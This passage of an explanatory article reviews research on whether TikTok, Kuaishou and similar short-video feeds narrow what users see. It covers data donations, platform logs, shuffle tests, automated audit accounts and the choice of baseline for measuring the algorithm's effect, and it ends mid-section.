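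The share of related videos was fairly steady after the first 100 videos. This is the most important result for filter bubbles, because the share should have kept climbing if clicks and recommendations had kept reinforcing each other. But the test lasted only a week or two, and a steady share of related videos doesn't imply steady variety. The related half of the feed could come from ten interests at first and two later on.

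Users also differ widely around this average. In the top quarter of users, 74% of videos were exploitation, against 31% in the bottom quarter. The top quarter liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the bottom quarter, and saw far more videos from accounts they followed. The paper concludes that likes and follows drive personalisation. However, the rule for labelling a video as exploitation also uses likes and follows. When someone likes more videos, a later video is more likely to match one of them and be labelled exploitation, even if TikTok doesn't use likes to choose what to show.

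The 31% figure comes from automated accounts run in the winter of 2022–23 and may be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of such audits are hard to reproduce and don't stay valid for long.

### A year on Kuaishou

The best evidence about new users comes from Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video app. *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2022) followed 569,975 people from the day they registered, 1 January 2021, to the end of that year. Three of the researchers worked for Kuaishou. The logs recorded which videos the app showed and which ones people watched, and Kuaishou had labelled the videos at three levels of detail.

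For each week that a person used the app, the researchers counted the narrowest categories and calculated the entropy of the broadest. Both measures rose for about two months. Then both fell, except that entropy stayed level among extremely active users. The researchers grouped people by how many weeks they used the app, so less committed users leaving can't easily explain the pattern.

This looks more like a filter bubble than anything in the TikTok histories, but people who watch more videos tend to see more categories, and novelty could make people watch more in the first two months than later. The researchers use normalised entropy to reduce this problem elsewhere in the paper, but not in these weekly curves. The result may also depend on how broad the category labels are, since Sukiennik and colleagues found opposite trends for broad and middle categories.

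Li and colleagues used the same measures for exposure and consumption, counting a video as watched if the person saw at least half of it. What people watched was less varied than what Kuaishou showed them, so users did narrow their own viewing. But exposure followed a similar course over the year, and because what people watch affects what Kuaishou shows them next, we can't tell from this comparison whether users or Kuaishou started the decline.

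The researchers also tested whether variety was linked to how accurately the feed was personalised, measuring accuracy by the share of videos shown that the person watched. The correlation across users was −0.05, close to zero. This is a weak test, because someone who watches whatever comes up gets a high score even if the feed is random. People who followed a wider range of creators watched a slightly wider range of videos, with a correlation of 0.17. That correlation disappeared when the researchers counted only creators whom people had followed outside the recommended feed, for example after a search. They infer that Kuaishou was missing some of its users' interests.

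In a year-long comparison by Piao and colleagues, over half of active users ended with lower entropy. The comparison used two datasets, one of videos and one from Microsoft News, which together held over 500 million records, according to Tsinghua University. But if the variety of what people view usually rises for two months before it declines, the result of comparing two points in time will depend on when the first measurement is taken.

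Shang and colleagues collected Kuaishou records differently, by hiring 10,000 volunteers to install software on their phones that logged each video and each reaction. They collected data for six months, but their paper analyses only the first week, with about 1.02 million interactions. That is roughly 15 per person per day, too few to measure reliably how varied anyone's daily viewing was, and the other months would be much more useful.

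| Study | People | Period analysed | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Counting How the Seconds Count* | 100 TikTok donors | 160 days | Topics by watch time, per day and overall |
| Zannettou and colleagues | 347 TikTok donors | 120 active days | Viewing time, completion and likes |
| Vombatkere and colleagues | 220 of the same donors | First 1,000 videos | Share of videos related to earlier ones |
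| Li and colleagues | 569,975 new Kuaishou users | One year | Weekly variety, shown and watched |
| Shang and colleagues | 10,000 Kuaishou volunteers | Seven days | Categories compared with the median user |

In the TikTok studies, feeds didn't narrow steadily over a few weeks or months, by the measures used. The Kuaishou logs suggest that variety can decline after an initial rise. These findings are compatible, because Kuaishou's users were new and many of the TikTok donors weren't. Differences between the apps, the labels or the two countries' users may also help explain the contrast. Only the Kuaishou logs cover a full year, and none of the five studies measures both topic turnover and breadth of exposure over that period.

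### How far back do the records go?

The TikTok studies are short partly because platforms limit how much history users can download. In 2026, *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* reported that users could download typically three months of history from TikTok and only seven days from Instagram, while YouTube let them choose the period. A comparison of all three apps can therefore cover only a week. Masood's donors typically received about six months of history, so a study's maximum length can depend on when it takes place.

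Three months of viewing history are enough to see topics come and go, but not to tell a lost interest from a seasonal one. Football might disappear from a fan's feed in June and return in August. The record would show the feed narrowing if recording ended in July, or broadening if it started then.

A formal request under the GDPR, the European data-protection law, can produce much longer records. In *The Challenges of Working with TikTok Data Donations*, Bruns (2026) describes a talk by Felicia Loecherbach, whose team collected 23 million activities from about 100 Dutch adolescents. The records covered 3.6 years on average, ranging from two days to nine years. They were more complete than the files from TikTok's own download function, which had a temporary fault at the time. But the requests took longer, some files were too large to process, and repeated requests produced different data.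 Bruns reports no results on variety from the talk.

Missing videos can also distort long records. The files contain only addresses and times, so researchers must fetch the videos afterwards, and older videos are more likely to have disappeared. If a researcher can recover 90% of last month's videos but only half of those from three years ago, the early days will seem to cover fewer topics and the feed will seem to have broadened. Comparing equal numbers of videos would correct for the smaller samples, but topics whose videos creators or TikTok had deleted more often would still be underrepresented.

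Researchers can instead ask the same people to donate again every few months. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* describes a German study that asked for donations in late summer 2024 and again in February and early March 2025. Of the 845 TikTok users in the first round, 49 donated their histories, and only 8 of those donated again. If each file covered three months, even these 8 histories would be missing most of the autumn.

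## Could chance alone make each day look narrow?

The TikTok donors' top five topics made up a much larger share of their watch time on a typical day than over the whole 160 days. Some of that difference would appear even if TikTok picked every video at random from a mix that never changed, because researchers identify each day's top five after seeing what the person watched.

Dice show the same effect. Each face of a fair die comes up about 17% of the time in the long run, but the most common face in a set of 12 rolls comes up about a third of the time on average. The next 12 rolls will usually have a different most common face. Someone who looked only at the most common face in each set might conclude that the die was loaded towards a new number each time.

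### How varied would a random day be?

*Counting How the Seconds Count* gives enough figures for a rough estimate of how narrow each day would look by chance alone. The calculations below use those figures but aren't results from the paper.

The median donor's top 5, 10, 20 and 50 of the 100 topic clusters took 21%, 33%, 52% and 83% of watch time over the 160 days. Suppose the clusters within each of these bands had equal shares. The researchers could analyse about 36,000 videos per donor, or 225 a day. If a cluster has a share *p*_i, its chance of being absent from 225 independent videos is (1 − *p*_i)^225, so

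expected number of clusters in a day = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*_i)^225]

| Clusters, by long-run rank | Share of each | Expected number in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 4.2% | 5.0 |
| 6–10 | 2.4% | 5.0 |
| 11–20 | 1.9% | 9.9 |
| 21–50 | 1.03% | 27.1 |
| 51–100 | 0.34% | 26.8 |
| All | | 74 |

A random day would therefore include about 74 clusters, but the donors' days included 52.5 on average. About 100 independently drawn videos would be enough to reach 52 clusters, so by this count a real day was about as varied as a random day less than half as long.

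The share that a day's top five clusters would take by chance depends on how unevenly people divide their time between videos. If they watched every video for equally long, that share would be about 23%, barely more than the long-run 21%. When watch times are uneven, a single long video can lift its cluster into the top five, which raises both the share and the daily turnover. The table's figures are approximate because the exact ones depend on the shape of the distribution of watch times.

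| Standard deviation of watch times | Top-five share by chance | New clusters in the top five each day, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 23% | 2.4 |
| Equal to the mean | About a quarter | Over 3 |
| Twice the mean | About a third | About 4 |
| Three times the mean | About two-fifths | Over 4 |

Suppose someone swipes away half of her videos after 2 seconds and watches the rest for 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. The standard deviation of watch time across all her videos is then 1.6 times the mean, and her top five would take between a quarter and a third of her time by chance, compared with about half for the donors.

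Turnover is much weaker evidence, because the donors had 3.96 new clusters in their top five each day, about what chance would produce if the standard deviation were twice the mean. People's top topics could therefore change from day to day even if their interests, and TikTok's estimate of them, stayed the same.

### Why the gap isn't proof

The estimate treats all days as equally long, but short days contain fewer clusters, and long days don't fully make up for them. If half of a donor's days had 50 videos and half had 400, the average would still be 225 videos, but the expected number of clusters would fall from 74 to about 60, which would explain most of the gap. The paper gives a standard deviation of 8.4 clusters. If this is the spread across individual days, their lengths can't have varied nearly so much, because the short days would average 34 clusters and the long ones 87. If it is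 the spread across donors' averages, it doesn't rule out day lengths varying this much.

Watch time is also more concentrated on days with few videos. On a day of 50 randomly chosen videos, the top five clusters would take up about 30% of watch time if all watch times were equal, and over half if the standard deviation of watch times were twice the mean. An average that weights short and long days equally could therefore come close to the reported 50% without any real clustering.

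A few long videos can have a similar effect on longer days. At an average of 16 seconds each, 225 videos take an hour, and one ten-minute video takes a sixth of that time. One long recipe video can therefore make a day look devoted to cooking.

The long-run shares are also based on watch time, while the 52.5 clusters are based on the videos shown. If people quickly skip topics they dislike, the videos shown are more evenly spread than the watch time, and 74 is too low. With a perfectly even mix, 225 random videos would cover about 90 clusters. But 74 could also be too high, because it assumes equal shares for the bottom 50 clusters, and a donor may hardly ever see some of them. If half of those clusters together took only 2% of watch time, the expected total would fall to about 70.

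A few very heavy users could raise the average to 225 videos a day, and a donor with only 100 would see about 52 clusters by chance. But Masood and colleagues note that most users viewed about 300 videos a day. After allowing for videos that couldn't be analysed, that leaves about 210, which would still give 72 clusters.

Real clustering is probably part of the explanation, since uneven watch times don't affect the number of clusters, and day lengths would have to vary a lot to account for that gap. But the published averages aren't enough to show how large a part it plays.

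### The shuffle test

A shuffle test would use each donor's own record instead of these assumptions. The researcher randomly reassigns a donor's videos to days, keeping each video's cluster and watch time and the number of videos in each day. They then recalculate the number of clusters, the top-five share and the turnover. After repeating this 1,000 times, they compare each donor's real figures with that donor's shuffled ones.

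*Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses the same kind of shuffle on texts. Randomly reordering the words doesn't change how often each word appears, so any difference between the real text and the shuffled ones must come from word order. The study averages over many shuffles because any single one is a random draw.

The three imaginary viewers from earlier show how this would work. Suppose each watches 60 videos a day.

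| Viewer | Top-three share, real days | Top-three share, shuffled days |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (the same three topics daily) | 100% | 100% |
| Ben (three topics daily, always changing) | 100% | About 17% |
| Cleo (all sixty topics daily) | 5% | About 17% |

Ana's days are narrow because her overall mix is narrow, and shuffling doesn't change that. Ben's are narrow because he watches videos on the same topic close together. Cleo's real days are more varied than chance would make them. This could also happen on a feed that deliberately separates similar videos, as TikTok says its feed does.

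The test also copes well with overlapping clusters and missing videos, because these affect the real and shuffled days alike. But moving a long video to another day changes the total watch time of both days. The researcher could instead leave the watch times in place and shuffle only the cluster labels. This would keep the length of every day exactly, but lose any link between topic and watch time, such as someone watching cooking videos for longer than football videos. It would be sensible to try both methods.

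### Separating slow change from daily runs

Real days could be more concentrated than shuffled ones for several reasons. For example, a viewer's interests might change over months, so that she watches guitar videos all spring and gardening videos all summer, with no added tendency to stick to one topic on a given day. Shuffling her whole record would mix gardening videos into her April days and make her real days look narrow by comparison.

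More limited shuffles can separate these causes. One version keeps each session intact but moves sessions between days of the same week. *Randomized reference models for temporal networks* (2018), a survey of shuffling methods for changing networks, describes a similar method that reorders whole snapshots of a network without altering their contents. Another version shuffles individual videos within each week. For an imaginary donor, the results might be:

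| Version of the record | Top-five share of a day |
|---|---|
| Real | 50% |
| Sessions shuffled within each week | 47% |
| Videos shuffled within each week | 38% |
| Videos shuffled across the whole record | 33% |

Here, 3 percentage points come from similarities between sessions on the same day, 9 from runs of similar videos within sessions, and 5 from changes between weeks. The remaining 33 points would arise from her overall mix and chance alone.

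To keep day lengths similar, the researcher should swap sessions of about the same length. Swapping only sessions from the same time of day would also help, since someone may always watch news at breakfast and comedy at night. If a person has only one session a day, shuffling sessions can't affect her daily share, but shuffling the order of her days would at least show whether consecutive days are more alike than days chosen at random.

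A full shuffle can also move a topic to a date before the person discovered it. *Network dynamics of innovation processes* (2017) deals with this by leaving the first appearance of each item in place and shuffling only the later ones, which preserves the rate at which new items appear.

A shuffle can also change too little. *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (2016) shuffled the time gaps between a user's comments, which moved the boundaries between sessions but kept the comments in order. Many of the original sessions remained intact. If a shuffle leaves most of a pattern in place, a small difference between real and shuffled records doesn't show that the pattern is absent.

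### What have similar tests found?

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, used shuffle tests to check whether songs by the same artist cluster in time in the Last.fm records of 1,000 people, with about 19 million plays. For an artist who appeared *k* times, they cut the record from the artist's first appearance onwards into *k* equal pieces and used entropy to measure how evenly the artist's plays were spread over them. Four plays split 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, have 75% of the maximum entropy. Entropy was lower in the real records than in the shuffled ones, so plays of the same artist were bunched together. They found the same for individual listeners, though they checked only a few of the most active ones. Albums may explain much of this, since the entropy of some listeners' records dropped at around ten plays, roughly the number of songs on an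 album.

*Large-Scale User Modeling with Recurrent Neural Networks for Music Discovery* (2017) compared consecutive songs in 5,000 listening histories with all possible pairs of songs within each history. This is close to a shuffle test, because neighbours in a shuffled history are random pairs. Consecutive songs were more alike, and people typically played about 21 similar songs, lasting 1 to 1.5 hours, before a big change. Runs of this length would make sessions narrower than chance alone would. They would also narrow a day for someone who listens for only an hour or two, but much less for someone who listens all day.

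Film ratings also show runs, but of similar quality rather than similar topic. Hou, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *Memory effect of the online user preference*, gave each item a quality score, equal to its average rating from all users, and shuffled each user's sequence. The correlation between the scores of consecutive items was 0.36 for films on MovieLens and 0.17 for products on Amazon, and averaged zero after shuffling. About 28% of users' choices belonged to runs of more than ten items that were all above or all below the user's average, compared with about 0.6% if each choice were a coin toss. But six acclaimed films from six different genres would count as one run, so these results don't show whether people's topics were narrow.

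Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of scaling in human-interest dynamics*, did look at categories, using records from the Chinese sites Douban and Taobao and a mobile reading service. Very long runs of clicks in one category were far more common than in a process without memory, where the frequency of runs falls exponentially with their length. However, that comparison can mislead when a person clicks on some categories more than others. If shoes make up 80% of someone's clicks, long runs of shoes will occur by chance, alongside short runs of everything else. Combining the two gives more long runs than a single exponential curve predicts. Comparing each person's clicks with a shuffled version of them would account for this.

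People can browse in a regular order without having narrow days. In *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability*, Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues (2020) studied the browsing of 2,148 people in Germany. They compared entropy based only on how often people visited each site with entropy that also accounted for the order of visits, and concluded that routines made browsing 85% predictable on average. But someone who always checks her email and then Facebook is highly predictable, even though shuffling her visits would hardly change either site's share of the day. Measuring how narrow days are requires comparing the daily shares themselves.

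The test also needs enough items in each window. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) found that 80% of YouTube sessions in desktop records from over 300,000 Americans contained a single video. Such a session is entirely about one topic both before and after shuffling. Sessions on short-video apps are much longer, so they suit the test better.

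These studies mostly concern things people chose for themselves, such as albums and shoes, so they give only indirect evidence about feeds. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated accounts with an interest in gaming got a gaming video 68.4% of the time after another gaming video and 67% of the time after something else. For food, the figures were 56% and 49.7%. If each video were drawn independently, the two figures in each pair would be equal, so the gaming feed was close to random in this respect, while the food feed had a slight tendency towards runs of food videos. But the accounts' interests never changed. A real viewer's interests might change from day to day, which could make each day's feed much narrower than chance would, even if TikTok mixed the videos within each day at random.

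## What do automated test accounts show?

Automated test accounts show that TikTok can fill most of a new feed with one topic within a few hours of viewing, if the account reacts strongly to every video on that topic. Real users' histories look much broader, probably in large part because test accounts are rarely programmed with more than two interests and, unlike people, don't get bored of them.

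### How an audit works

A researcher opens a new account and assigns it an interest, such as cooking. A script scrolls through the feed and checks whether each video matches the interest, either by looking for certain hashtags or by sending the video's description to a language model. The script watches matching videos to the end, may like them or follow their creators, and skips the rest. It also records every video that comes up.

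In some audits, researchers train the account before they start measuring. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, most accounts spent their first day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then spent six days on the "For You" page. Neutral accounts skipped the training.

An audit also needs a baseline, because TikTok shows different videos even to accounts that behave identically. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran their accounts in pairs. For example, one account liked certain videos while the other only scrolled past the same number of posts at the same speed. In pairs where both accounts only scrolled, about two-thirds of the videos still differed. Only a larger difference is evidence that TikTok responded to the likes.

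### A week of gaming or food

Baumann and colleagues ran 42 test accounts on TikTok in the United States between June and August 2024. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026. Fourteen accounts were set up to favour gaming videos, fourteen to favour food videos and fourteen to favour both. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the account's interests. If it did, the account liked the video, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. If not, the account played only 5 to 10% of it. Each account ran for about a week and watched roughly 3,000 videos.

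| Interest | Matching videos | Videos before amplification began, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 67.4% | 66 |
| Food | 52.3% | 140 |
| Both | 67.2% | 93 |

Amplification began at the point where a statistical test detected a lasting change in the share of matching videos. For most accounts, this happened within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing.

TikTok removed the accounts that had no interests, so the researchers had no neutral baseline. One substitute they used was how often each group of accounts saw the other group's topic. Gaming made up about 3% of the food accounts' videos, and food made up about 2% of the gaming accounts' videos. These figures are probably too low for a baseline, because food videos left little room for gaming videos. But the effect would still be very large if the baseline were several times higher.

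Gaming's share varied widely between accounts, from 53% to 92%, and the average across the separate accounts is about 75%, higher than the headline figure. The six gaming accounts that started in June got between 53% and 66%, while the eight that started in July or August got between 76% and 92%. TikTok's algorithm, the supply of gaming videos or some detail of the set-up may have changed during the summer. The same audit would have produced quite different results if it had run for only one of those months.

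Once amplification had begun, the gaming feed was a steady mix in nearly random order, with a gaming video hardly more likely after another gaming video than after anything else. Gaming videos came in runs averaging about three, roughly what independent random draws would produce. The food accounts had a slightly stronger tendency towards runs. In a second model, which let feeds switch between hidden phases, the food feeds switched more often, so some of this apparent tendency may reflect slow changes in how many food videos were offered.

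A feed like the gaming one is about equally narrow over a session, a day or a week. In this respect the test accounts resemble Ana, who watches the same three topics every day, rather than Ben, whose topics keep changing.

The researchers also divided the number of different hashtags each account saw by the total number it saw, counting repeats. Accounts with more matching videos had lower ratios, with correlations of −0.92 for gaming, −0.80 for food and −0.71 for both. For example, two gaming accounts each saw between 2,200 and 2,500 videos. In one, 55% of the videos were about gaming and the hashtag ratio was 28%. In the other, 92% were about gaming and the ratio was 15%.

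Some of this link is automatic, since gaming videos share hashtags and leave less room for other subjects. The ratio also falls over time in any feed as hashtags repeat, so its steady decline during the week isn't evidence that the feeds kept narrowing. The comparison between accounts is more informative, and it suggests that the extra gaming videos didn't add enough new hashtags to make up for the variety they displaced.

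### What happens to a second interest?

The accounts with two interests reacted the same way to gaming and food, but their feeds rarely contained similar amounts of each. On average, gaming took up 49% of the feed and food 18%. Eleven of the fourteen accounts got more gaming, and three got more food. Two accounts started on 16 July with the same instructions. One got 81% food and less than 1% gaming, while the other got 79% gaming and 1% food.

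This is stronger evidence of a filter bubble than the figures for single interests. An account that reacts only to gaming gives TikTok little reason to show it anything else, but these accounts would have reacted to either topic. Probably one topic happened to appear more often early on, so it collected more likes and follows and continued to appear more often. If these accounts had belonged to real people, some of them would have stopped seeing videos about a hobby that still interested them.

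*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, which used 68 accounts, reports a similar result. In September 2025, the researchers gave 32 of the accounts an interest in cooking and in one polarising topic: the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Each of these accounts first searched for videos on both interests and watched 25 of each. After a day's pause, it spent up to an hour a day on the "For You" page for 15 days, watching, liking and bookmarking videos that matched its interests.

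Matching videos soon made up about 70% of these feeds, but nearly all of them were about cooking. After three days, the accounts searched for and watched another 25 videos on the polarising topic, which made almost no difference.

Another 32 accounts searched only for the polarising topic but still watched any cooking videos that came up. Eight accounts were assigned to each topic, and the number of videos they received about it over the 15 days varied widely.

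| Topic | Videos on the topic, eight accounts together |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

US politics stayed at about 60 to 80% of the feed, alongside a steady share of cooking videos. In the other feeds, cooking eventually dominated. The researchers suggest that TikTok may suppress topics associated with misinformation. They note that vaccine hashtags are about as popular as US politics hashtags, so popularity alone doesn't explain the gap. A filter against false claims doesn't explain it either, because half of the climate accounts had searched for videos supporting climate science and saw almost nothing on the subject.

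The design also favoured cooking, because the accounts watched every cooking video but skipped videos that took the opposite side on their polarising topic. An account that supported vaccination, for example, would skip some videos about vaccines, and TikTok could easily treat those skips as a lack of interest in the whole subject. A fairer test would have the accounts skip some cooking videos too.

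Whether this counts as a filter bubble depends on what we are worried about. The feeds moved away from conspiracy theories, which many people would welcome, but they also lost one of the account's two interests. The politics feeds weren't always narrow, because the share of matching videos dropped to about 20% near the end of the third and sixth days before recovering. An audit that covered only one of those periods would have found a fairly broad feed.

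### Imitating two real people

The accounts above reacted to every matching video in the same way. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao and colleagues tried to make the behaviour more realistic by training a model on recordings of two people watching 1,719 short videos between them. The model predicts how long the person would watch a video from its pictures and sound. The researchers then ran it on new accounts on the Chinese video site Bilibili. After 800 videos, the number of categories in a window of 50 videos had fallen by 20% when the model imitated the first person and by 40% when it imitated the second.

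At these people's average viewing times, 800 videos would take the first person under two hours and the second about five, so the falls were rapid. But there was no comparison account that watched at random. Bilibili may start every new account with an unusually wide selection, in which case some of the fall would happen whatever the account did.

The model also imitated viewing times only roughly. The first person watched a video for 7.8 seconds on average, and the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.1 seconds. The second person watched for 21.9 seconds on average, and the predictions were off by 19.1 seconds, almost the same error as that of a general-purpose language model with no training on the recordings.

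The researchers also measured escape potential, which is how much a feed's mix of categories changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the account reverses its usual watch times.

| Platform | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin (TikTok's Chinese version) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Bilibili responded most in both cases, but the order of Douyin and Kuaishou differed between the two people. With only two people and no baseline, these figures aren't enough to rank the platforms firmly.

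When the first person's habits were reversed on Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of the feed to about 6%, and two kinds of musical performance rose to a combined 18.5%. But the feed stayed about as concentrated, with the ten largest categories making up about half of it both before and after.

### Is watch time enough?

Most of these accounts liked or bookmarked videos as well as watching them, so it isn't clear which signal TikTok responded to. In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) changed only the watch time. They used a logged-out browser, started from 4,000 videos on four political subjects, and twice followed a chain of 50 recommendations from each video. In one version, a script watched every video for 3 seconds. In the other, it watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant a language model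 rated the title on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Subject | Average relevance, 3 seconds each | Average relevance, longer for relevant videos |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| China in general | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| South China Sea dispute | 0.10 | 0.12 |

(The paper gives totals over the whole chain, which the table divides by 50.)

Watch time alone clearly made a difference, even within 50 videos and without an account. The effect was much larger for the two broad subjects, perhaps because YouTube had many more videos that matched them.

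Relevance to one subject isn't a measure of diversity, though the paper interprets this result as a rapid narrowing of diversity. The feeds leaned towards Russia, but at least 68% of their videos had no relevance to it, because each relevant video scores at least 1 and the average was 0.32. A longer chain might have leaned further, since even the gaming accounts on TikTok needed an average of 66 videos before amplification began.

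### Do the findings last?

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes an attempt in January and February 2025 to repeat earlier audits, mainly those by Boeker and Urman in 2021 and Vombatkere and colleagues in the winter of 2022–23. The work took about nine person-months. One team's published code lacked important parts, and the link to the other team's code was broken. TikTok had also changed its website, and about a quarter of the items in the feed were now adverts.

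The main result that failed to replicate was the ranking of signals. In 2021, following a creator influenced the feed most, then watching a video for longer, then liking it. In 2025, watch time came first. However, when the researchers asked TikTok for the accounts' records, the viewing histories were nearly complete but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true for ordinary users who used only the website. TikTok may have ignored those actions, so the new ranking could reflect a fault in the website rather than a change in the algorithm. If the website had the same fault in 2024, the whole effect in the gaming and food audit may have come from rewatching rather than from likes and follows.

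The repeat study also found a lower similarity between the feeds of identical accounts, about 10% instead of 35%, and suggests that TikTok now explores more. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one is based on shared videos and the newer one on hashtags.

A third disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The repeat study found that watching a video four times had a much stronger effect than watching it once, and contrasts this with earlier findings that watching past 75% of a video added little. But Boeker and Urman themselves concluded that longer viewing had more influence, although one of their measures suggested the opposite.

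One result did hold up, as about 36% of videos matched the accounts' interests, within the 30 to 50% that Vombatkere and colleagues had estimated for real users. This is far below the 67% for gaming in 2024, even though the 2025 accounts had a much wider set of interests, including films, food, pets, comedy and relationships. Much of the gap is probably because the gaming accounts rewatched every match and left other videos almost at once, whereas most of the 2025 accounts watched the other videos to the end. An audit's result therefore depends a great deal on how differently its accounts respond to videos that match their interests and videos that don't.

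An audit's result also depends on its length. In the 2025 accounts that liked matching videos, the share of matching videos fell for about the first 1,000 videos and then rose steeply. Researchers who stopped at 800 would have concluded that liking videos makes a feed less personalised.

TikTok also tries to detect automated accounts. It banned 5 accounts towards the end of the 2025 audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up there. *Auditing Recommender Systems*, a 2023 paper on how regulators could check platforms, warns that some systems may recognise test accounts and treat them differently. If so, even an account that isn't banned may not receive the feed an ordinary user would.

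US audit results may become outdated especially quickly. A new joint venture took over TikTok's US operations in January 2026 and plans to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, according to Backstage's *Cracking the Code*. Audits from 2024 and 2025 tested the system before that change.

### Why do real histories look broader?

The donors in *Counting How the Seconds Count* spent about half of each day's watch time on five topics, but most of those topics changed by the next day. A test account with a single fixed interest can't show this pattern. Its script responds the same way to the two-thousandth gaming video as to the first, though many people would be bored by then. These audits therefore leave out boredom, which may be one of the main things that widens a feed.

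The two kinds of study also count topics differently. Suppose gaming fills 67% of a feed and the rest is spread evenly over 30 other topics. The effective number of topics is then about 6. If we divide gaming into five equally common kinds, such as Minecraft videos and football games, the effective number rises to 17. An audit that only records whether each video is about gaming will report 67% in both cases.

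Test accounts are also new, so the audits cover the early period that most donated histories miss. The jump within 200 videos shows that a feed can narrow well before such a history begins. But a new account's first videos are a poor baseline, because TikTok has almost no data about the user yet. The feed has to be broad at that point, so any successful personalisation will look like narrowing.

Finally, the audits cover much less viewing than the donated histories do. The YouTube Shorts chains contained 50 videos, the Bilibili accounts watched 800, and the gaming and food accounts about 3,000. The donors whose histories Vombatkere and colleagues used had viewed an average of about 26,500 videos each. A week is too short for a new hobby, a change of season or much of the news to alter what someone wants to watch.

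The findings are therefore compatible. If a feed can pick up an interest within 66 to 140 videos, it could adapt to interests that change from day to day, since a typical donor watched over 300 videos a day. The feed could then be narrow on each day but broad over the half-year. This assumes that a feed adapts as fast for an established account as for a new one, which these audits didn't test.

### Why use scripts at all?

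Auditors know that their test accounts are unrealistic. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) describe scripted accounts as "flat", but they also explain that real users are a difficult alternative because they have tastes and past experiences that researchers can't fully observe or control. If a woman's feed fills up with gardening, researchers may not be able to tell from her history alone whether TikTok pushed gardening or she had just moved to a house with a garden. A test account's interest stays the same, so a change in its feed must have another cause, and comparison accounts can help to rule out trends and chance.

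Their own solution is to let a language model decide how each account behaves, following a fixed description of a person. They ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. Groups of accounts shared the same description but gave the platform a different age, gender or location. For a rule of behaviour π and two versions of a profile, *s*₀ and *s*₁, they estimate

effect = average outcome with (*s*₁, π) − average outcome with (*s*₀, π)

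The outcome could be the share of political posts in the feed, or how varied the feed is. Because both groups of accounts follow the same rule, a systematic difference between them must come from how the platform responds to the profile. The accounts can still act differently, since each one reacts to the posts it gets, but those differences are part of the platform's effect.

This reply is convincing about cause and effect, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is for real people. Results from a script apply to human users only if the script behaves like them in the ways that matter, which for filter bubbles include getting bored and taking up new interests. Researchers could program both behaviours. A script could stop watching videos on a topic after the first 200, or start watching videos about a new hobby every week, and the researcher would still know exactly which topics it was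 programmed to favour at each moment.

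## Does the algorithm narrow the feed, or the user?

A viewer and an algorithm shape a feed together, so researchers can't tell from a narrow feed alone which of them narrowed it. To measure the algorithm's effect, they need to know what the same person would have seen without it. Nobody can observe that, so every study uses a substitute as its baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result.

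*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes a customer who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat. By counting such clicks, analysts have estimated that recommendations generate roughly 10 to 30% of websites' activity and revenue. But some of those customers would have searched for a hat anyway, so the true effect may be much smaller. Similarly, an algorithm that fills a fan's feed with football has narrowed her viewing only if she would otherwise have watched something else.

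### Narrower than what?

Suppose a woman's personalised feed has an effective number of 12 topics in a week. The figures below are invented, but all five comparisons could be true of her at once.

| Baseline | Effective number of topics | The personalised feed seems to |
|---|---|---|
| Videos she finds by searching | 6 | Widen her viewing |
| Newest posts from accounts she follows | 9 | Widen it |
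| The most popular videos in her country | 15 | Narrow it |
| Her own feed in her first week | 18 | Narrow it |
| A random sample of the whole catalogue | 40 | Narrow it |

A user's searches come closest to showing what she would watch without recommendations. But people usually search when they already know what they want, and she might search more widely if the feed disappeared. The newest posts from accounts she follows aren't a neutral baseline, because she chose those accounts and the ones that post most often take up most of the space.

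The list of popular videos is the comparison that best fits the definition of a filter bubble, because software selects the list but doesn't personalise it. But its variety depends on what is popular. During a World Cup it might be mostly football, and a user's usual feed would then seem to widen her viewing even though the feed hadn't changed.

Comparing a user's feed with the one from her first week can't separate the algorithm's influence from changes in her own interests. Almost any selection, including a human editor's, looks narrow next to a random sample of the catalogue.

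Findings about Spotify's effect on musical variety depend on the baseline. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) compares people's listening before and after they joined Spotify, and finds that joining expanded the range of music they played. That result includes the effect of gaining access to a vast catalogue. Studies that compare different kinds of listening within Spotify have found that recommendations are associated with less variety.

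### Who follows recommendations?

Many studies compare people who follow recommendations with people who ignore them. The difference between the two groups has two parts:

followers' variety − ignorers' variety = effect of recommendations on followers + difference that would have existed anyway

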